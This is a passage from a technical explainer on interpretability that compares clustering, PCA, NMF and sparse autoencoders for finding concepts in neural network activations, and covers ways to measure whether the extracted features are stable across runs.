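Clustering can propose concepts that nobody thought to look for. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues built ACE, an early and influential system for this, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took 50 photos and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They resized every segment, passed it through the classifier Inception-V3, and ran k-means with 25 groups on the activations of a late layer. They kept only the 40 segments nearest each centre, and dropped groups that were too small or came from too few photos.

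This procedure keeps at most 1,000 of a class's 7,250 segments, so ACE in effect adds a large noise category to k-means. The remaining groups are coherent. When thirty people were asked to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. This shows that the segments nearest the centres look alike, but not that the full clusters do.

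ACE ranks the groups by a score that estimates how often moving an image's activation towards a group's concept would increase the network's output for the class. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. This makes sense, because 48 of the 50 training photos the researchers inspected contained a jersey. The researchers also found separate groups for calm, wavy and shiny sea, and left open whether the network distinguishes them. K-means may have split one large group, because the number of groups was fixed at 25. ACE is still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) speeds up its calculation of concept directions.

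Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, object that ACE cuts up the photos without consulting the network, so its groups may reflect the segmentation more than the network's own concepts. The resized pieces also look unlike the whole photos on which the network trained. Their own framework clusters activations from whole images. It runs k-means separately on each class and treats the centres as prototypes, usually five or ten per class. A new image gets its class from the nearest prototypes, so the researchers can compare the accuracy of the prototypes with that of the original classifier. They tested three places to cluster in ResNet34, an image classifier with four main blocks of layers:

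| Where k-means runs | Digits (MNIST) | Objects (STL10) | Bird species (CUB-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original classifier) | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| One averaged activation per image | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Each image location, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Each image location, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Clustering the averaged activations takes almost no computation, but doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies. The other two options assign each location to a prototype and count it as a vote for a class, which also produces a map of the image. Including earlier blocks makes the map more detailed but lowers accuracy. The loss is 26 percentage points on the birds, though Boubekki and Clemmensen describe it as slight. Accuracy probably falls because different species share many local details, such as sky, branches and plain feathers. Since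 k-means runs on each class separately, such details get nearly identical prototypes in many classes, and their votes are close to random.

Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the prototypes reproduce the network's reasoning, or even that they make the same mistakes. The last block is probably the best compromise, because it locates the evidence and its accuracy stays within four points of the original classifier's on all three data sets.

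### Grouping units

Clustering can group units as well as inputs, given some measure of how alike two units are. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, grouped the units of InceptionV1 in two stages. They first listed the 200 images that excite each unit most and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the lists, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either. Two units with 40 images in common score 40/360, or 0.11. To avoid comparing every pair, they used a hashing method that puts two units with similarity *s* into the same group with this probability:

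$$P = 1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$$

For *s* = 0.11, this is about 94%. The first stage is therefore very permissive, and may group units for cars with units for roads because both appear in the same photos. The second stage compares where in the image the units respond, and keeps two together if their active regions overlap strongly in at least one of up to 100 sampled images. The curve detectors from *Zoom In* shared a group after the first stage, but the second separated them by orientation.

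Park and colleagues then showed people image patches from six units, one of which was an intruder from outside the group. People wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for the automatic groups and 6.1% for groups picked by hand. When all six units were random, the comparable error rate was 30.6%. People often see themes in unrelated images, so a group that looks meaningful is weak evidence without such a baseline.

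Another approach is to turn co-activation counts into a graph and look for communities, or densely linked sets of units. If two units are each active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, chance alone would make them coincide on about 10. If they coincide on 60, their correlation is 0.56. The analyst turns every count into a score of this kind, removes weak links, and searches for the division of the graph with the highest modularity:

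$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{M} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2M}\right)^2\right]$$

*M* is the number of links in the graph, *L*ᶜ is the number inside community *c*, and *d*ᶜ is the number of link ends attached to its members. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links, three of them inside each triangle. Treating each triangle as a community gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36, while putting all six units in one community gives 0. The widely used Louvain algorithm starts with each unit in its own community, moves units between neighbouring communities as long as this raises the modularity, then treats each community as a single unit and repeats.

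*Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023) applied Louvain to MobileNetV2, trained to classify ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It used rank correlations between activation strengths instead of counts, and kept links above 0.3. The graph included the ten output units, so the classes in a community help to interpret it. One community contained the four vehicles, another deer, dog and horse, and a third frog, bird and cat. Changing the algorithm's resolution setting from 1.0 to 1.2 merged the two animal communities, so here too the number of communities is partly the user's choice.

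Horta also ran the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, a comparison that Elman's tree lacked. The algorithm again returned three communities, but each mixed animals with vehicles, and the modularity was 0.22, compared with 0.49 for the trained network. This is good evidence that training produced the division, although a single untrained network does not show how much such results vary by chance.

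### One label for each item

The main weakness of ordinary clustering is that it gives each item one label, while an activation usually mixes several properties, as in the red car example. Units can also mix properties, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot split the unit for cat faces and car fronts between two groups.

Soft clustering gives each item a degree of membership in every group. These degrees normally add up to at most 1, so a red car might be rated 50% "car" and 50% "red", even though it is fully both. The degrees are therefore better suited to expressing doubt about which group an item belongs to than to recording several properties at once.

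A single label is enough for some of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, but not for others. In a separate set of 750 responses, a language model identified 1,229 comparisons, because some responses offered several metaphors, which no single label can describe. But 617 responses committed to one metaphor, and these can be sorted by what they compare time to without losing much. Of these, 85% chose a river.

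A single label therefore does little harm when the alternatives are mutually exclusive, as with the digit in an image, or when the property of interest dominates the distances. Cutting inputs into smaller pieces also helps, since a segment of a photo has fewer properties than the whole. One label is often enough to find inputs worth examining, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the aeroplane classifier relied on padding.

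The weakness can also distort comparisons between methods. Yu and colleagues compared their own clustering method, which learns a fixed set of prototype vectors, with SAE features from a Qwen model. Removing a cluster's direction changed the model's confidence on film reviews by 0.30, compared with 0.06 for the SAE. But for the SAE, they assigned each token only to its strongest feature and averaged the activations of the tokens that shared it. This turns the SAE into another clustering method and discards the other features active on each token, so the result is weak evidence of how much the full set of features can explain.

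## Finding directions with matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

An activation that mixes several properties needs a description with several parts. Matrix factorisation provides one by treating each activation as a weighted sum of directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write k-means and its main alternatives as versions of a single problem:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD^{\top}\rVert^2$$

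Each row of *A* is one recorded activation. The columns of *D* are directions, which together form the dictionary. Each row of *Z*, called a code, lists how strongly each direction is present in one activation. An activation *a* is roughly z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and the aim is to minimise the total squared error.

Without further constraints, the problem has no unique solution, because mixing the directions in a dictionary and undoing the mixing in the codes gives exactly the same reconstruction. Each method therefore adds constraints on *Z* and *D*, which largely determine the kind of category it finds.

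### Four photos under four sets of constraints

The weak-red photos from the first section show the differences. Their activations were (3, 2, 0) for the red car, (3, 0, 0) for the blue car, (0, 2, 3) for the red apple and (0, 0, 3) for the green apple.

| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the dictionary | Directions for the four photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1, otherwise zeros | None | Average car, average apple |
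| PCA | None | Directions at right angles, with length 1 | Car versus apple, red |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers | No negative numbers | Car, red, apple |
| SAE | Few non-zero numbers, which a small network calculates | Usually length 1 | Car, red, apple, among other solutions |

With two groups, k-means returns the centres (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The squared error is 4, all of it from differences in colour that the centres average out.

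Principal component analysis (PCA) first centres the data, here by subtracting the average activation, (1.5, 1, 1.5). It then calculates the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0 & -2.25 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -2.25 & 0 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it stretches without turning. The amount of stretch is the variance along each direction. The first is (0.71, 0, −0.71), with a variance of 4.5, and the second is (0, 1, 0), with a variance of 1. The third has a variance of 0, so two directions reconstruct all four photos exactly. If red were strong, the red direction would come first, but the directions would be the same.

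PCA gives "red" its own direction but puts "car" and "apple" on the same one, with the cars at +2.1 and the apples at −2.1. A PCA direction is often a contrast between two things like this, so a researcher who looks only at the inputs at one end will mislabel it. PCA also returns at most as many directions as the layer has units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is too few to give every feature its own direction if the layer holds more features than units.

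Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only addition, so one part can't cancel another. With three parts, it reconstructs the photos exactly from "car", "red" and "apple", and no other three parts would do so, apart from rescaled versions of these. This example is unusually clean because the data include a car and an apple with no red in them. If every car were red, "car" and "red" could merge. Plain NMF also requires activations without negative numbers, such as those that follow a ReLU. Semi-NMF relaxes this requirement by allowing negative numbers in the dictionary, while Convex-NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations.

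SAEs limit how many features can be active at once but not how many the dictionary contains. This sparsity narrows down the possible sets of features but doesn't always leave only one. For example, if each photo can have up to two active features, "car", "red" and "apple" give a perfect reconstruction, but so do "red car", "red apple" and a direction for "not red", with the same total number of active features.

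### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder uses them to build a reconstruction, x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

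Each row of the encoder matrix detects one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. The decoder matrix is therefore the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants *b* to reduce the loss:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

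The penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that remain. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 2, and the SAE assigns it strength z. The loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the assigned strength is 1.8. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents this.

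Gao and colleagues use TopK instead, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, but it gives a simple input as many active features as a complicated one. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

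In this example, a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 and four features is applied to a layer of three units. To keep the arithmetic short, all constants are zero and each feature's encoder row equals its direction. The input is a new photo of a red car, with activation (3, 2, 0.5).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder reading | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Red | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
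| Apple | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red apple | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, about 2% of the activation's squared length.

The same SAE reconstructs the earlier red apple, (0, 2, 3), poorly. The readings are 2 for "red", 3 for "apple" and 3.6 for "red apple", so TopK keeps the last two. Their sum is (0, 2.16, 5.88), with a squared error of 8.3, because the apple is counted twice. "Red" and "apple" alone would have given a perfect reconstruction. Training reduces such errors, for instance by giving the "apple" detector a negative weight on redness. But the encoder still calculates each reading in a single step, while NMF searches for good codes over many steps. Shi and colleagues report the argument, made in defence of the simple encoder, that the network itself may be unable to use information that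 takes a long search to recover. Nobody had tested this argument when its proponents proposed it.

Some features stop firing during training. A feature that never reaches the top *k* doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training can't improve it. Gao and colleagues, who call a feature dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They set each encoder row equal to its decoder direction at the start of training, and added a small extra loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that, even with the extra loss, dead features took much longer to revive when few features could be active, and some of the sparser SAEs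 never fully recovered.

### What better reconstruction is worth

Fel and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE with Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF on four vision models: ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT. At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better. The researchers left out PCA because its codes aren't sparse, k-means because its sparsity can't vary, and plain NMF because it can't handle negative activations.

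The table gives their figures for DINOv2. The first column of results comes from dictionaries of 2,000 features, of which 90% are inactive on a typical input. The second comes from a separate test on collages of four objects, in which the researchers looked for a single feature that indicates whether a given object is present.

| Method | Variance explained | Accuracy at detecting objects |
|---|---|---|
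| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 80.1% |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 81.4% |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 80.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 83.0% |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 76.5% |
| PCA | Not compared | 79.8% |
| k-means | Not compared | 76.8% |

The gap in reconstruction is large, but the researchers fitted both NMF variants by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, and other fitting methods might narrow it. The advantage disappears in the collage test. The objects came from sets of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, and none of these methods did much better than that. An SAE is a good way to compress activations sparsely, but this doesn't show its features are the right ones. Fel and colleagues also found that the SAEs' features varied more between seeds than those of the NMF variants.

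A reconstruction can score well and still make the model much worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their largest SAE back into GPT-4, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure whose baseline is the effect of setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

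Squared error also gives most weight to directions with high variance, whether or not the network relies on them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE in which 593 features clustered around one such direction. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's later activations and its output had two such features. Disrupting the direction after the first token barely changed the output.

### Choosing the dictionary size and the number of active features

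Researchers usually set the dictionary size as a multiple of the number of units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses four times as many features as units and picks the L1 penalty that leaves about 50 features active. In one robot's network, a constant offset made up 88% to 95% of every activation's length, and no penalty gave about 50 active features until the researchers removed the offset. *Med-SegLens* (2026), on medical images, tried 8, 16 and 32 times the number of units. The researchers chose 16 because the smallest dictionary gave broad, less interpretable features and the largest had many dead ones.

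As in k-means, reconstruction error is a poor guide to dictionary size, because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. As the number of features rose from 768 to 98,304, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number active at once stayed between roughly 35 and 44. An SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could, as Gao and colleagues note, reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation, but its dictionary would contain no useful categories.

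The number of active features matters just as much, because a limit that is too strict favours blends. If only one feature can be active on the red apple photo, "apple" leaves an error of 4 and the blend "red apple" leaves 0.04. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They limited the SAE to 5 active features. The SAE mixed features that tended to occur together and had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Comparing methods by their error at equal sparsity, as Fel and colleagues did, can thus favour the worse dictionary.

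The blends can also be negative. If two features rarely occur together, the direction for one may include some of the other with a minus sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

To find a suitable number of active features, they suggest training SAEs at several settings and calculating the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions, which rises when features are blended. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure rose sharply below about 200 active features, and SAEs near that point did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The measure is better for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one, because it sometimes barely changes over a wide range of settings.

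The best number of active features also depends on the property, so 200 would be a poor universal target. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked in Gemma-2-2B for features that detect a word's first letter. These were cleanest with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though the results varied by letter.

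### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with an uppercase "L" and another for words that start with a lowercase "l". This splitting does little harm, because someone who wants the general category can add the two features together.

An SAE can split a category that has no parts, so a split is not reliable evidence that the network distinguishes the subtypes. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Makelov and colleagues, who used data consisting of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no smaller groups inside them. A dictionary of 1,000 random features still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

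Absorption is more serious because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S" but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component, so the information about the first letter had moved from the general feature into the specific one. Deleting the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but deleting it after removing that component had no significant effect.

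The L1 penalty explains why. In a simulation, Chanin and colleagues made a general feature active on 25% of inputs and a specific one active on 5%, always together with the general one. Suppose both have strength 1 and directions at right angles. If the SAE keeps them separate, the penalty is 2 on 5% of inputs and 1 on another 20%:

$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.30$$

Alternatively, the SAE can use a combined direction for the 5% and leave the general feature silent there. With directions of length 1, the combined feature needs a strength of √2, or 1.41:

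$$0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.27$$

Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so training favours the second, and the simulated SAE did learn it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition. Features are stable when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. "Starts with S" and "short" violate this condition because "short" can't occur without "starts with S".

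Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. They consider their estimates conservative, although Shi and colleagues note that the rates depend on hand-set thresholds and lack an estimate of false positives. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can't reveal absorption, because they show only where the feature fires. Finding where it fails to fire requires a labelled set of inputs that should activate it.

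Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. The general features in the first part therefore can't rely on more specific features in later parts. Shi and colleagues report that this cut absorption of first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 and reduced the explained variance by two percentage points. The improvement seems well worth that loss, but the researcher has imposed the hierarchy, so finding one in the dictionary is not evidence that the network has it.

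Avoiding absorption doesn't guarantee the right features either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs fitted to artificial data in which some features occurred only alongside others. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, and none merged features in the way that theory predicts. However, they all failed to recover the full dictionary, and few of the learned features matched a true one.

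### Larger dictionaries do not settle on one list

Leask and colleagues tested in two ways whether larger dictionaries eventually reveal a final list of features, complete and with no item that divides further. First, they added features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, and found that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE (cosine below 0.7), such as one that fired on the phrase "make sure", usually improved its reconstruction, and adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%.

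The second test was whether the features in a large dictionary could be broken down. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and represented each direction with about four of them. It represented "Albert Einstein" as a combination of features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with "E".

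Large dictionaries contain features for combinations of properties because these features make activations sparser. For example, three colours and three shapes require six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". The loss favours this sparser solution even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A large enough SAE can therefore behave much like a clustering method, using a separate feature for each combination instead of reusing a smaller set of colour and shape features.

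The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that it analysed only the directions, without testing activations or interventions. The network may well have a distinct "Einstein" feature that happens to lie near "science" and "German". Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

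### Which method to use

| Method | Use it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The categories are mutually exclusive, or a quick overview is enough | Secondary properties disappear into the averages |
| PCA | A few directions should capture most of the variance, or another method needs fewer dimensions | One direction may combine unrelated concepts |
| NMF | The activations are non-negative and a modest number of additive parts is plausible | Properties that always occur together merge |
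| SAE | There are many millions of activations, with many properties present in different combinations | Features may be dead, split, absorbed or blended |

For a few thousand images and a layer that ends in a ReLU, NMF is usually the better starting point, since an SAE has far more parameters to fit and more settings to get wrong. For a language model, an SAE is the natural choice for discovering properties that nobody has listed in advance. If the property is known and labelled examples exist, an ordinary linear classifier is likely to detect it better than an SAE. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on detecting first letters, none of the public SAEs they examined matched a linear classifier.

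## Measuring whether categories are stable

Fel and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features varied more between random seeds than those from matrix factorisation. If a second run produces different categories, the first set may reflect chance more than the network. To test stability, researchers repeat the extraction with something changed, such as the seed, decide which categories correspond, and compare their agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The choices made at each step can change the result considerably.

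### What to change between runs

| What changes | What a stable result supports |
|---|---|
| The extraction method's seed | The category doesn't depend on the method's random choices |
| The sample of inputs | The category doesn't depend on a few particular inputs |
| Settings, such as the number of clusters or the dictionary size | The category isn't a product of one setting |
| The network's own training seed | The training recipe tends to produce the category |

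The training-seed test measures how reliably the training procedure produces a category, so a category that appears in only one network out of ten may still be real in that network. The cosine between a feature in one network and a feature in another is meaningless, because the two networks' coordinates don't correspond. Researchers have to compare which inputs activate the two features instead. They can still compare clusters by the inputs they contain, since both networks receive the same inputs.

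A new SAE seed can change both the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) changed only the starting weights in their seed tests. Lim and colleagues note that using the same data order probably makes features easier to match, so agreement should be lower when the data is also reshuffled.

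*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) lists several ways to change the inputs: drawing a random subsample, drawing with replacement, adding noise, and projecting the data onto a few random directions. Too large a change destroys the structure, while too small a change produces meaningless agreement, and there is no general rule for choosing the size. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) reports that adding noise revealed cluster structure better than resampling did. Methods that make no random choices, such as exact PCA, always pass a seed test, so testing their stability requires different inputs.

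### Comparing two clusterings

Each run numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 3 in one run may correspond to cluster 8 in another. The Jaccard overlap, which Park and colleagues used on lists of images, can identify the corresponding clusters. For two clusters, it is the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose one run splits six inputs into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another splits them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}, so only c has moved. {a, b} overlaps with {a, b, c} by 2/3, and {c, d, e, f} overlaps with {d, e, f} by 3/4.

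To score the clustering as a whole, one can count pairs of inputs. Six inputs form 15 pairs:

| | Together in run 2 | Apart in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together in run 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Apart in run 1 | 3 | 6 |

The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the runs agree, whether they put the pair together or apart. Here it is (4 + 6) / 15, or 0.67.

The adjusted Rand index corrects this figure for chance. Run 1 puts a share *p* = 6/15 of the pairs together, and run 2 puts *q* = 7/15 together. If someone shuffled the inputs at random but kept the cluster sizes, the expected Rand index would be:

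$$E = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.19 + 0.32 = 0.51$$

The adjusted index measures how far the score has moved from this expectation towards perfect agreement:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{Rand} - E}{1 - E} = \frac{0.67 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} = 0.32$$

More than half of the pairs would have agreed by chance, so a Rand index of 0.67 is only about a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

The gap between the Rand index and the adjusted index widens as the number of clusters grows, because most pairs are then apart in both runs. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, show that these pairs largely determine the Rand index, although they are weak evidence of agreement. Two unrelated clusterings of 100 inputs into ten groups of ten have an expected Rand index of 0.83 and an expected adjusted index of 0. The unadjusted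 index is therefore almost useless for clusterings with many groups. The Jaccard formula can also be applied to pairs, ignoring those that are apart in both runs. It gives 4/9, or 0.44, for the six inputs, but its expected value for unrelated clusterings isn't zero.

Another weakness of the adjusted index is that large clusters dominate it. A cluster of 100 inputs contains 4,950 pairs, while five clusters of ten contain only 225 in total. Suppose a second run reproduces the large cluster exactly but builds each new small cluster from two members of each old small cluster. The adjusted Rand index is still 0.93, although five of the six original clusters have disappeared.

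Scoring each cluster separately avoids this problem. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes a standard tool that clusters many altered copies of the data, finds the closest match to each original cluster in each copy, and averages the Jaccard overlaps for each original cluster. In the example, the large cluster would score 1 and each small one 0.11. Researchers need these separate scores if they want to name and discuss particular clusters.

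The chance correction also depends on what counts as a random clustering. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, point out that the usual adjusted index holds the cluster sizes fixed, whereas k-means fixes only the number of clusters. For the six inputs, the index rises from 0.32 to 0.33 if the sizes can vary, and falls to 0.13 if the number of clusters can vary too. Gates and Ahn show that this choice can change which clusterings look most alike, so a close ranking shouldn't depend on one version of the index.

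### Comparing two dictionaries

The usual measure of similarity between two features is the cosine of their decoder directions, but one also needs a rule for deciding which features to compare. Suppose two runs each find three features, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

One-to-one matching uses each feature once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, two of the three features pass, since A2 and B3 reach only 0.68.

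Best-match comparison lets several features share a partner. B2 is the best match for both A2 and A3, and all three run A features pass. The result depends on the direction of the comparison, however. Starting from run B, the best-match scores are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.68, so only two features pass.

The best-match rule takes much less computation and gives every feature its own score, but it can hide cases where one run has split a feature and the other has not. In practice the difference may be small. When Gerasimov and colleagues checked their best-match results against one-to-one matching, the sets of matched features overlapped by 0.978.

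Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend summarising the one-to-one matches by their average, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here π pairs each of the *n* features in one dictionary with a different feature in the other. The example gives (0.95 + 0.68 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.79. The vertical bars mean that opposite directions count as a perfect match. This suits methods such as PCA, where a direction's sign is arbitrary. In an ordinary SAE, strengths can't be negative, so opposite directions represent different properties and the signed cosine is better.

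PW-MCC is an average, so very different sets of features can have the same score. A score of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, or that 60% match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.5. Reporting the share of features above a threshold of 0.7 would distinguish these cases, since the share is 100% in the first and 60% in the second. But cosines of 0.69 and 0.10 both fall below the threshold and count the same, so it is best to report both the average and the share, or the whole distribution.

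The common cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient because it allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. In SAEs with 64 or 128 active features, the activations of stable features and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of automatic descriptions of matched features from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. The cosine thus seems a reasonable guide to whether two features are the same, at least for SAEs trained on the same layer.

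The share of features that count as stable can depend heavily on the matching rule, so it is hard to interpret unless the rule is given. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one set-up, 48% of features had a best match above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which matched the encoders and decoders separately and required both matchings to choose the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. Fewer features pass the stricter test partly because two features can have similar decoder directions but different encoders.

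With many runs, one can estimate how likely each feature is to return. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to each anchor feature:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs that contain a match for feature } i}{\text{number of other runs}}$$

They call a feature stable if this reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

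Few researchers can do 96 runs, but using only a few makes the label for each feature less reliable. In their main experiments, Lim and colleagues used three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 would pass this test a quarter of the time, and another quarter of the time it would have no match in either run and look completely unstable. Three runs are adequate for estimating the overall share of stable features, but they are weak evidence about any single feature.

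### Comparing whole subspaces

Two runs can find the same region of activation space and still disagree about every feature in it. Suppose three features in one run point along the first three axes of a large layer. In another run, three features have these coordinates on the same axes:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These directions are at right angles to one another, like the originals. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, so each can produce every activation that the other can.

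To detect such cases, Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions of one run's unstable features and found the few dimensions that captured most of their variation. They then measured how well these dimensions captured another run's unstable features. On GPT-2, the dimensions worked almost as well for the second run as for the first, so both runs' unstable features lay in much the same region even though the individual features differed.

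This measure needs its own chance baseline because a subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions captures about 60% of the squared length of random directions. The comparison is therefore most informative when the subspace is small. Even then, it supports a weaker claim than matching features does, because a researcher who knows the subspace doesn't know which directions within it to name.

### Chance baselines

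A chance baseline is the score that the same procedure gives after someone has removed the real structure. Different baselines remove different things:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cluster labels | The cluster sizes | Any link between the two clusterings |
| Each coordinate shuffled separately across inputs | Each coordinate's range and spread | Relations between coordinates |
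| A randomly rotated dictionary | The angles between its features | Any link to the other dictionary |
| An untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned |

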